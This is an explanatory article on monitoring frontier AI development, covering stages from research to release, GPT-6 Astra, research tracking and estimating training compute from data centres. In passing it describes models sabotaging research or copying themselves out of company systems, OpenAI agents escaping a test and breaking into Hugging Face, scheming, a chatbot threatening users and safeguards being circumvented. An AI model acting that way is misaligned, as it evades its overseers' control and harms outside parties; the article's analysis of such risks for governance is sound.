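# Monitoring AI research before release and monitoring released AI systems

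## What can be observed at each stage of a model's development

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, which people can use for many tasks and build into many products. A few companies make such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each model takes long research and months of computing before anyone outside the company can try it. Governments, researchers and competitors can monitor this work before or after release. Pre-release monitoring means observing research, plans, training and the developer's own use of a model before release, and post-release monitoring means observing the model's behaviour, use and effects afterwards. Release here means making the model available to people outside the developer, even a small group, though laws differ on what counts as release.

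Before release, an observer mostly sees plans and activities, such as a line of research, an order for chips or a computation that is still running. Plans may fall through, and even a training run that is well under way reveals little about what the finished model will do. After release, anyone with access can question and test the working system. The distinction is less clear in the weeks when a developer's employees are already using a working model that outsiders can't access.

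GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published dated accounts of several stages of its development. But this means nearly all of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements. The table lists the stages in their usual order.

| Stage | What exists to observe | Who could observe it | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | People, papers, early results | The team; outsiders through papers and job moves | Whether to pursue the method at all |
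| Small experiments | Short runs on few chips | The team | Method, data, design |
| Planned run | Money, chips, buildings, power | Management, suppliers, investors, neighbours of the site | Size, date, security, whether to start |
| Pre-training | Busy chips, falling error, checkpoints | Training staff; the data-centre operator sees the load | Data, length of the run, whether to finish |
| Post-training | Checkpoints, test results, behaviour | Training and safety staff, invited testers | Behaviour and safeguards |
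| Internal use | Behaviour in real work, activity logs | Employees, invited assessors | The model's tools and access |
| Limited release | Behaviour with the first outside users | Chosen customers and testers | Scope and pace of wider release |
| General release | Users, uses, incidents | Anyone, though only the developer sees all the logs | Filters, access, withdrawal |
| Later updates | New versions, changed behaviour | Staff first, then users | The next version |

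### Before the training run

A research programme, a sustained line of work towards a method or capability, starts before anyone plans a particular model. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that the results of the RLSlow project in mid-2023 were the first to convince him and his colleagues that they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released its first such model to the public, o1-preview, in September 2024. For more than a year, a few people had good reason to expect a large advance, but there was no product for anyone else to test.

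Researchers try out ideas in short runs on a small share of the company's chips, and the results help them decide which ideas to test in larger runs. Outsiders can barely see these experiments because they require no new construction. This is also the stage at which changing course is easiest. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while staff used smaller-scale training to check behaviour and safeguards, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

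A planned run at the frontier leaves bigger traces, because someone has to pay for the chips, house them and power them. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to a Russian-language news report, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A site of that size has suppliers, a power company and neighbours, but none of them can tell from the building which model it will produce, or when. The developer can still change nearly everything, including whether to go ahead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the paused run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

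### Pre-training and post-training

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes them. Training begins with a large stage called pre-training, in which the model receives an enormous amount of data piece by piece and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, the computation adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable.

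Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the common "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, the usual approximation for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Observers care about this quantity because it ties an abstract model to chips, electricity and time, which they can try to count.

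The developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Staff can test a checkpoint or go back to it if the training run goes wrong. A thief can also copy it.

During pre-training, the main thing to watch is the model's prediction error on data kept out of training. The standard measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among e^0.99, or 2.7, equally likely tokens, compared with fewer than 2.3 for the latest models.

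Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI's data covered 13 models, and the chart also shows an internal OpenAI model, which they left out of the fit. Outsiders could therefore see some of the progress in pre-training and draw their own conclusions.

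This measurement gives only limited information about a model, however. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. OpenAI also concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they are almost three years apart. Someone who had watched only this number would have concluded that OpenAI made very little progress between 2023 and late 2025.

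Post-training is the later training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, that shapes what the pre-trained model does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress in capabilities sped up in the same few months that developers increased their use of reinforcement learning. Models also began to use more computing on each answer at about that time, so the timing alone can't show how much each change contributed. One of Epoch's measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. That test allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on that setting. If so, whether an observer sees progress at this stage depends partly on which tests they choose.

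At this stage, staff can test a model that behaves much like the eventual product. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, after a few days of new evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. In OpenAI's rules, "Critical" roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

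A model's behaviour can still change at this late stage. OpenAI reports that after new robustness training, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to talk the model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusal training doesn't remove the underlying ability, and OpenAI still restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

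### Internal use, release and updates

A developer's employees usually get a model before the public does. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the gap at weeks or months. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

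OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the same post.

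*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that companies test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, before any internal use. For Astra, OpenAI adopted an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as intended) that could block internal use. The public learned of this evaluation from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release.

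That timing is typical of the formal documents. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, is dated 2 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has chapters on training data, internal deployment and outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, followed on 3 September. Outsiders learned much of what they know about Astra's early stages after those stages were over.

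In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to the model that day and promised it to all paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. A limited release lets the developer see how the first outside users behave while it can still narrow or slow the wider release. After general release, many more people can observe the model, and they try things that no test team thought of. However, users see only their own conversations, and only the developer has the full record.

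Updates then repeat much of the sequence. The training summary covers Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November with its own chapter on internal deployment, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. The stages of different models also overlap. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes a statement in which OpenAI disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, six days before Astra's release.

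### Whether to look before release

In January 2025 the usual practice was to test a model shortly before the public got it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this borrows its logic from ordinary products. A crash test before sale makes sense because a car in the factory endangers hardly anyone outside it. A powerful model can do harm while it is still in the building, and METR gave three routes:

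- Someone steals the parameters, or the research secrets needed to rebuild the model, and uses them without any of the developer's safeguards.
- Employees misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, while the public doesn't know that it exists.
- The model itself pursues goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. This could happen even during training.

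A test that comes after internal use has begun can't prevent the second or the third, and it does little about the first. METR adds a point about reversibility that I'd call the core of the argument if this were

 a matter of theft alone. A company can end the risk from public access by withdrawing the model, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use. Stopping a training run does not help in the same way, because the parameters already exist and someone can still steal them. METR therefore asked developers to forecast and test capabilities earlier, to secure the parameters before building stronger models, and to disclose their policies for models the public can't see. It did not want them to drop testing before release, which it considered necessary and insufficient.

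One argument for concentrating on released models is that many harms depend on users. *AI governance challenges part 2*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, notes that abilities such as reading and writing text are dangerous or harmless depending on what people do with them. Inspecting a training run cannot reveal who will later use the model to write fraudulent letters. Harm can also depend on the setting, since a customer may retrain the model or connect it to tools that its developer never tried. The examples in CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users once it was in public use, and ChatGPT, whose safety precautions people got around within a day of its launch.

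CFG draws the opposite lesson from these failures, arguing that governments should step in before development starts because tests before release miss so much. Whether that follows depends on the harm. Waiting for evidence from real use was tolerable with Bing, because Microsoft could correct it while people were using it, but it would not be tolerable for a stolen model that helps its new owner attack a power grid. CFG's example of a leaked model, Meta's LLaMA, is also weaker support for monitoring before release than it seems, because the parameters leaked after Meta had begun sharing them with outside researchers.

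METR's third route was largely hypothetical in early 2025. It became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development too for a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. That seems roughly right, provided that someone recognizes in time which level a model has reached.

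Holding back a dangerous model limits what outsiders can observe. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that an AI able to automate AI research could become impossible to correct before the public sees it, and that a large gap between internal and public models might be very harmful. The wider that gap, the less outsiders can learn about the frontier from a released model.

### Three tests for a method of observation

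Three tests apply to every method in the sections that follow: how early it gives warning, how often it is wrong, and whether the observer can act on the warning.

Whether a warning is early enough depends on the last moment when action would still help, which differs by harm. Safeguards against misuse by customers need to be in place by the release, while protections against theft need to be in place by the first checkpoint worth stealing, which may come months earlier. OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August, 27 days before its release. That left enough time to strengthen safeguards against misuse by customers, but there were already checkpoints that could be stolen.

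A monitoring method can miss dangerous cases or flag innocent ones. The share of innocent cases it flags is its false-alarm rate, and when dangerous cases are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. For example, if 2 of 200 training runs are dangerous, a method that catches both and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces about ten false alarms and two true ones. For most methods, nobody knows how often either error occurs. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra on 1 September, but this is a single case, judged by the company that raised it, so it can't be used to estimate a rate. Pachocki's memory of RLSlow has a similar weakness, because it concerns a project that succeeded, and there is no count of the projects that inspired equal confidence but failed.

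Acting on a warning takes access and authority, and people who have one often lack the other. OpenAI could pause its work on Astra in August, and it paused the activities that fell short of its new security controls. A reader of the same announcement could patch software and write to a legislator, but could not stop the run.

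## Following research programmes through papers, hiring and leaks

Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to journalists long before there is a model to test. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments collect this information continuously. They said technologies such as facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments, although researchers had been working on them for well over a decade. Under their proposal, officials would read public research and test products available to ordinary customers, without needing privileged access to companies. Some information would be shared confidentially where national security was at stake.

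### How the tracking works

Suppose an official wants to know whether anyone is close to a model that is much better at mathematical reasoning. The official would first choose indicators, such as the number of papers on the subject, scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), and the size of the datasets and the amount of computing power used to produce published results. Whittlestone and Clark note that inputs such as data and computing power can sometimes give an earlier warning than benchmark scores.

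Another method is to count papers. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (2021) developed a search strategy for finding AI papers and broke the results down by country, organisation and research sponsor. Raw counts can mislead because the whole field is growing. If papers on reasoning rise from 500 out of 50,000 to 900 out of 90,000, there are 80% more of them, but their share is still 1%. Searches also miss topics that have no settled name yet. Clustering software helps with this by grouping papers that cite one another, so a fast-growing group can stand out before anyone has named it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publishes a map of science that works this way.

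Besides papers, an observer can follow authors and job openings, since a company that stops publishing still has to hire. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, which an observer could search for a sudden run of openings in one speciality. Such a run would show that the company intends to hire in that speciality, but not that it has a working method.

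The official can then compare the attention a subject receives with its progress on benchmarks. Many papers and flat scores suggest a field is stuck, while rising scores from a handful of papers deserve a closer look. Whittlestone and Clark suggested this comparison for research funding, but it also works for early warning. Experts still have to interpret the change. Whittlestone and Clark thought occasional expert meetings were too slow to be a government's main source of information, and that continuous monitoring could show officials when to call one.

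In 2021 they pointed to CSET, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and Stanford's AI Index as already doing some of this work, but worried that such projects lacked government data and might not last. Much of the regular counting still happens outside national governments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, study which institutions take part in AI preprints. Even simple counts can be unstable. The AI Index's report lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025, whereas the web version of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35.

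These counts describe countries and fields fairly well. A single programme is much harder to find, because it may produce only one or two papers, and researchers published 919,486 AI papers in 2025, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* (2026).

### OpenAI's reasoning models

The clearest early trace of o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI from 31 May 2023. It compared two ways to train a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's answers. The researchers trained one version only on whether final answers were right, and the other on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They then had a language model write many solutions to each mathematics problem and kept the one that the reward model rated highest. The version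 trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the version trained on final answers.

The language model didn't learn from these scores. Lightman and colleagues called training it on them a natural next step and said that they had intentionally left it out. In retrospect, that is the most informative remark in the paper. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and Diplomacy, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make the methods behind them general. He argued that much slower and more expensive answers would be worth paying for on hard problems. His public announcement came close to describing o1 fourteen months before its release. At about the same time, the RLSlow results that Pachocki recalls were convincing people inside OpenAI.

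On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a possible breakthrough and linked it to a project named Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics. Reuters had not seen the letter. Within days, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, that Q* combined a search through possible lines of reasoning with the kind of step-by-step scoring that Lightman's team had published. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed most of the excitement as nonsense but also guessed that Q* was an attempt at planning, which he said nearly every leading laboratory was working on. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and aimed to improve reasoning.

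So specialists could identify the general direction almost ten months ahead, but they had less success identifying the method. OpenAI says that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it has never published the full training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a comparable model, reported that it had tried both step-by-step reward models and tree search without success. An observer watching for the method Lambert guessed might therefore have been looking for the wrong thing.

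### DeepSeek's published methods

DeepSeek was far more open. In February 2024 its *DeepSeekMath* paper introduced a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization. The usual method needs a second large network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. DeepSeek's method has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the others. In the basic version, an answer with reward rᵢ receives the score

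Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answer more likely. DeepSeek later used this method to train R1, its reasoning model.

In May 2024 the company published DeepSeek-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters that uses only 21 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheap to run. DeepSeek charged so little for it that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut their own prices within weeks. That July, a profile in the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported admiration abroad, including from the chief analyst of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis and Clark, the co-author of the 2021 proposal. DeepSeek released a preview of the reasoning model in November and DeepSeek-V3, the large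 model that the reasoning model is built on, in December.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value. The warning times in the table run to the release of o1-preview in the first case and to the market reaction in the second.

| Public trace | Date | Months of warning | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | May 2023 | 15 | Whether OpenAI would train the language model itself this way |
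| Brown joins OpenAI | July 2023 | 14 | Method, budget, date |
| Reuters on Q* | November 2023 | Almost 10 | Whether it worked beyond school mathematics |
| Reuters on Strawberry | July 2024 | 2 | Release date, strength |
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | Almost 12 | Whether it would work on a large model |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | Almost 9 | Whether DeepSeek would build a reasoning model |
| Preview of R1 | November 2024 | 2 | Full model's strength and cost |
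| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 1 | How markets would respond |

DeepSeek's competitors acted on the evidence more than eight months before stock market investors, who could have read the same papers. Better collection of evidence would not have helped investors much. Whittlestone and Clark similarly feared that a government measurement office might do good work but have no connection to the people who make decisions.

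### Programmes that came to nothing

Both histories, like Pachocki's memory of RLSlow, start from a success, and in hindsight almost any earlier paper looks like a warning. Other programmes that drew attention stalled. In October 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI had dropped Arrakis, a model meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, because it had fallen short of expectations. Outsiders learned of Arrakis only after OpenAI had dropped it. Meta, by contrast, announced in April 2025 that it was still training Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters. A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta did not release it that year.

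Public competitions can also end after disappointing progress. Amazon ran an annual contest from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items and stow them on shelves. Whittlestone and Clark believe it ended because progress was slower than Amazon had hoped. Someone who had treated the contest as an early sign of warehouse automation would have been too optimistic, at least about the timing.

These cases can't give a reliable false-alarm rate, because they are the ones that people remember. To estimate the rate, an observer would have to log each report as it appears, with a prediction and a date by which to check it, and also record the important models that arrived without any entry in the log. Until someone has done this for a few years, a leak about a secret programme is a reason to ask questions and read more papers, but hardly enough to justify a regulatory decision.

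### How much the laboratories still publish

The method depends on companies continuing to publish, and the leading ones have become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, was urging academics to publish openly because frontier companies were sharing less of their research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. That delay would have cut the warning provided by *Let's Verify Step by Step* from 15 months to nine.

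Some AI companies publish little research. According to Herald Business, a preprint by the Stanford professor John Ioannidis and his team found that 166 of 317 AI companies worth more than a billion dollars had never led a research paper. OpenAI employs about 4,500 people, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers. It still accounted for 39.4% of the group's citations, so an observer who followed its few papers would have seen a good deal of influential work.

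The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it can't establish a decline because it reports a total over many years. Its sample is "unicorns", which normally means private start-ups, so it probably leaves out Google and Meta. The evidence for a decline therefore comes mainly from the AI Index's finding about disclosure and from press reports.

A method's publication is little guide to whether anyone will scale it up. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No known detection method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But Scher also reports that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that some of the most important innovations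 have different benefits at small and large scale. A published result from a small experiment can therefore overstate or understate what a frontier laboratory would gain from the idea. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, tested its method on a model with seven billion parameters, about 1% of R1's size.

### When AI agents do the research

Much of this evidence depends on companies employing human researchers. Brown's new job was informative because companies need rare specialists, and the leaks about Q* came from employees. If AI agents take over most of the work, a company can expand a programme by running more copies, without hiring. Scher expects agents to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially smaller models that run on consumer hardware. Most AI research currently needs both experts and computing power. With capable enough agents, it would need only computing power,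 which a secret data centre could supply.

Companies may also keep the best agents to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, ten expected no release, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. Interviewees who expected secrecy often argued that a release would help competitors, or that companies would gain more by using scarce chips for their own research. As a reason to release, many pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. Only 25 of the 182 people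 invited took part, so the proportions may not hold for the field.

If the majority is right, outsiders will learn less from papers and job moves, so they will depend more on developers' own measures of their progress. However, monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher proposes classifiers that read the agents' prompts, tool use and outputs and flag forbidden research. The classifiers would have to cover virtually all the relevant chips to give much confidence, and a model or its user could disguise the work.

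### Monitoring people and restricting research

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to read what researchers publish, but governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to control part of the research. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

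The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, decentralised training and more efficient AI chips. An international body would classify each restricted activity as either "controlled", meaning permitted under monitoring, or "prohibited". Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

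American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new idea might come from any of them.

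Several of these measures need no new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of tracking key researchers as "high" and of monitoring their computers and research activities as "medium". The ratings don't cover whether a parliament would approve such tracking or a court would allow it.

Scher's later catalogue contains 28 possible mechanisms. It favours automated code review for known organisations, and intelligence gathering and whistleblowers for finding secret projects. One of the more promising ideas is to inspect the methods used in large training runs. A group could test a forbidden idea on a few hidden chips, but if it then needed a large monitored data centre to exploit the idea, inspectors could notice an unfamiliar algorithm in the code. The check would fail if the group had a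 large enough data centre of its own.

One objection, based on scientific freedom, is that a government shouldn't decide which ideas researchers may investigate or discuss. The precedents in the MIRI draft partly support this objection. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unresolved, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also classed cryptography as a military technology until 1996, which held back its wider development and use. Scher himself warns that officials could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

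Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on chips alone would not last. They use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. At the estimated rate, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years, and governments would eventually have to decide whether to monitor ordinary people's computers. They argue that a narrow restriction on research now would avoid that. They also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

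This is a good reply to someone who already wants a halt and hopes to achieve it by controlling chips alone. It gives anyone who doubts that a halt is necessary no reason to accept the restrictions, and Asilomar is a weak precedent for compulsory interviews and prison sentences. Criminal penalties would also make monitoring harder. Scher guesses that they would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but the researchers who carried on would have strong reason not to publish. Public papers like those that gave almost a year's warning of R1 would disappear, and monitors would have to rely largely on informants and intelligence services to find the remaining programmes.

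## Estimating a planned training run from data centres, chips and power

The largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a city. These are harder to keep secret than ideas, so an outsider can estimate the biggest run a developer could start. The observer finds the developer's data centres, estimates how much power they can use, and converts that into a number of chips and then into training compute. Each step adds some error.

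The most detailed public work of this kind is a database kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) said that the database covered 13 American sites at its launch, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By November 2026 it covered 96 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share at about 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The database therefore probably omits more than half of the capacity, although the largest sites are the most likely to be included.

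### Finding the site

Most searches for data centres begin with a written source. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for recently cleared land. They compared the buildings they found with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft buildings they came across while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

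In satellite images, large cooling fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation usually distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, such images are poorly suited to finding sites from scratch and better for following construction at a known location. Free images with ten-metre resolution can show land clearing, but counting small fans requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

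Local permits help with the estimate. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and the application may give the number and size of the generators, the number of buildings and the owner. But companies don't always build what the permit describes. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) was allowed 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. In Southaven, Mississippi, where the company generates power for its data centres, the data vendor Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in images from May 2026, with a capacity of 1.3 gigawatts (GW). The state had permitted 41 permanent generators with a similar capacity, about 1.2 GW, but none of those had been installed.

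### From cooling equipment to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, its size and its fans. The estimate is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

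IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. Most checks showed less agreement. Epoch's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the figures it had for comparison, even after it had adjusted the model to fit those figures. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

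Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. That figure was implausible for a building of its size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Using several kinds of evidence reduces the risk of error. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

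The number of chips is then the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, can be used to check this method. The company's prospectus describes a first group of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using about 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of that group at 239 MW, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip. An outsider who got 239 MW from the cooling equipment and knew the type of chip would get the right number of chips. If the power estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the result would be between 79,000 and 154,000 chips.

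However, satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the type from records of who bought which chips, assuming that the chips start running about three months after the sale. It compares different types by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. The type makes a large difference. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest by power, at 1,037 MW, with 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had 946 MW but 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. Epoch's results answer the objection about power fairly well, but the objection about chip type still holds because Epoch has to rely on sales records to identify the chips.

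### From chips to training compute

The last conversion is a multiplication:

C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak number of operations each can perform per second, u is utilisation (the share of that peak the training run achieves) and t is the duration in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

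Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how this total changes under different assumptions, using ranges that are also hypothetical.

| Assumption changed | Lower result (FLOP) | Higher result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 25% or 50% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
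| Duration of 30 or 180 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% or 100% of the chips used | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All three together | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |

The highest result in the last row is 40 times the lowest. If the number of chips is also uncertain by a factor of 1.4 each way, the ratio grows to nearly 80. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. Even so, a single figure would suggest far more precision than the method has.

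How much this matters depends on the question. Every result in the table is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the legal threshold in the EU's AI Act, so a poor estimate would be enough for an official who only wanted to know whether the run would exceed that threshold. The same evidence would not show whether the run would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Product specifications can also mislead. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia normally doubles its quoted figures by assuming that the chip can skip many zeros, so Epoch AI halves them. "GB200" can mean either one graphics processor or a unit containing two. A mistake about any of these would double or halve the estimate.

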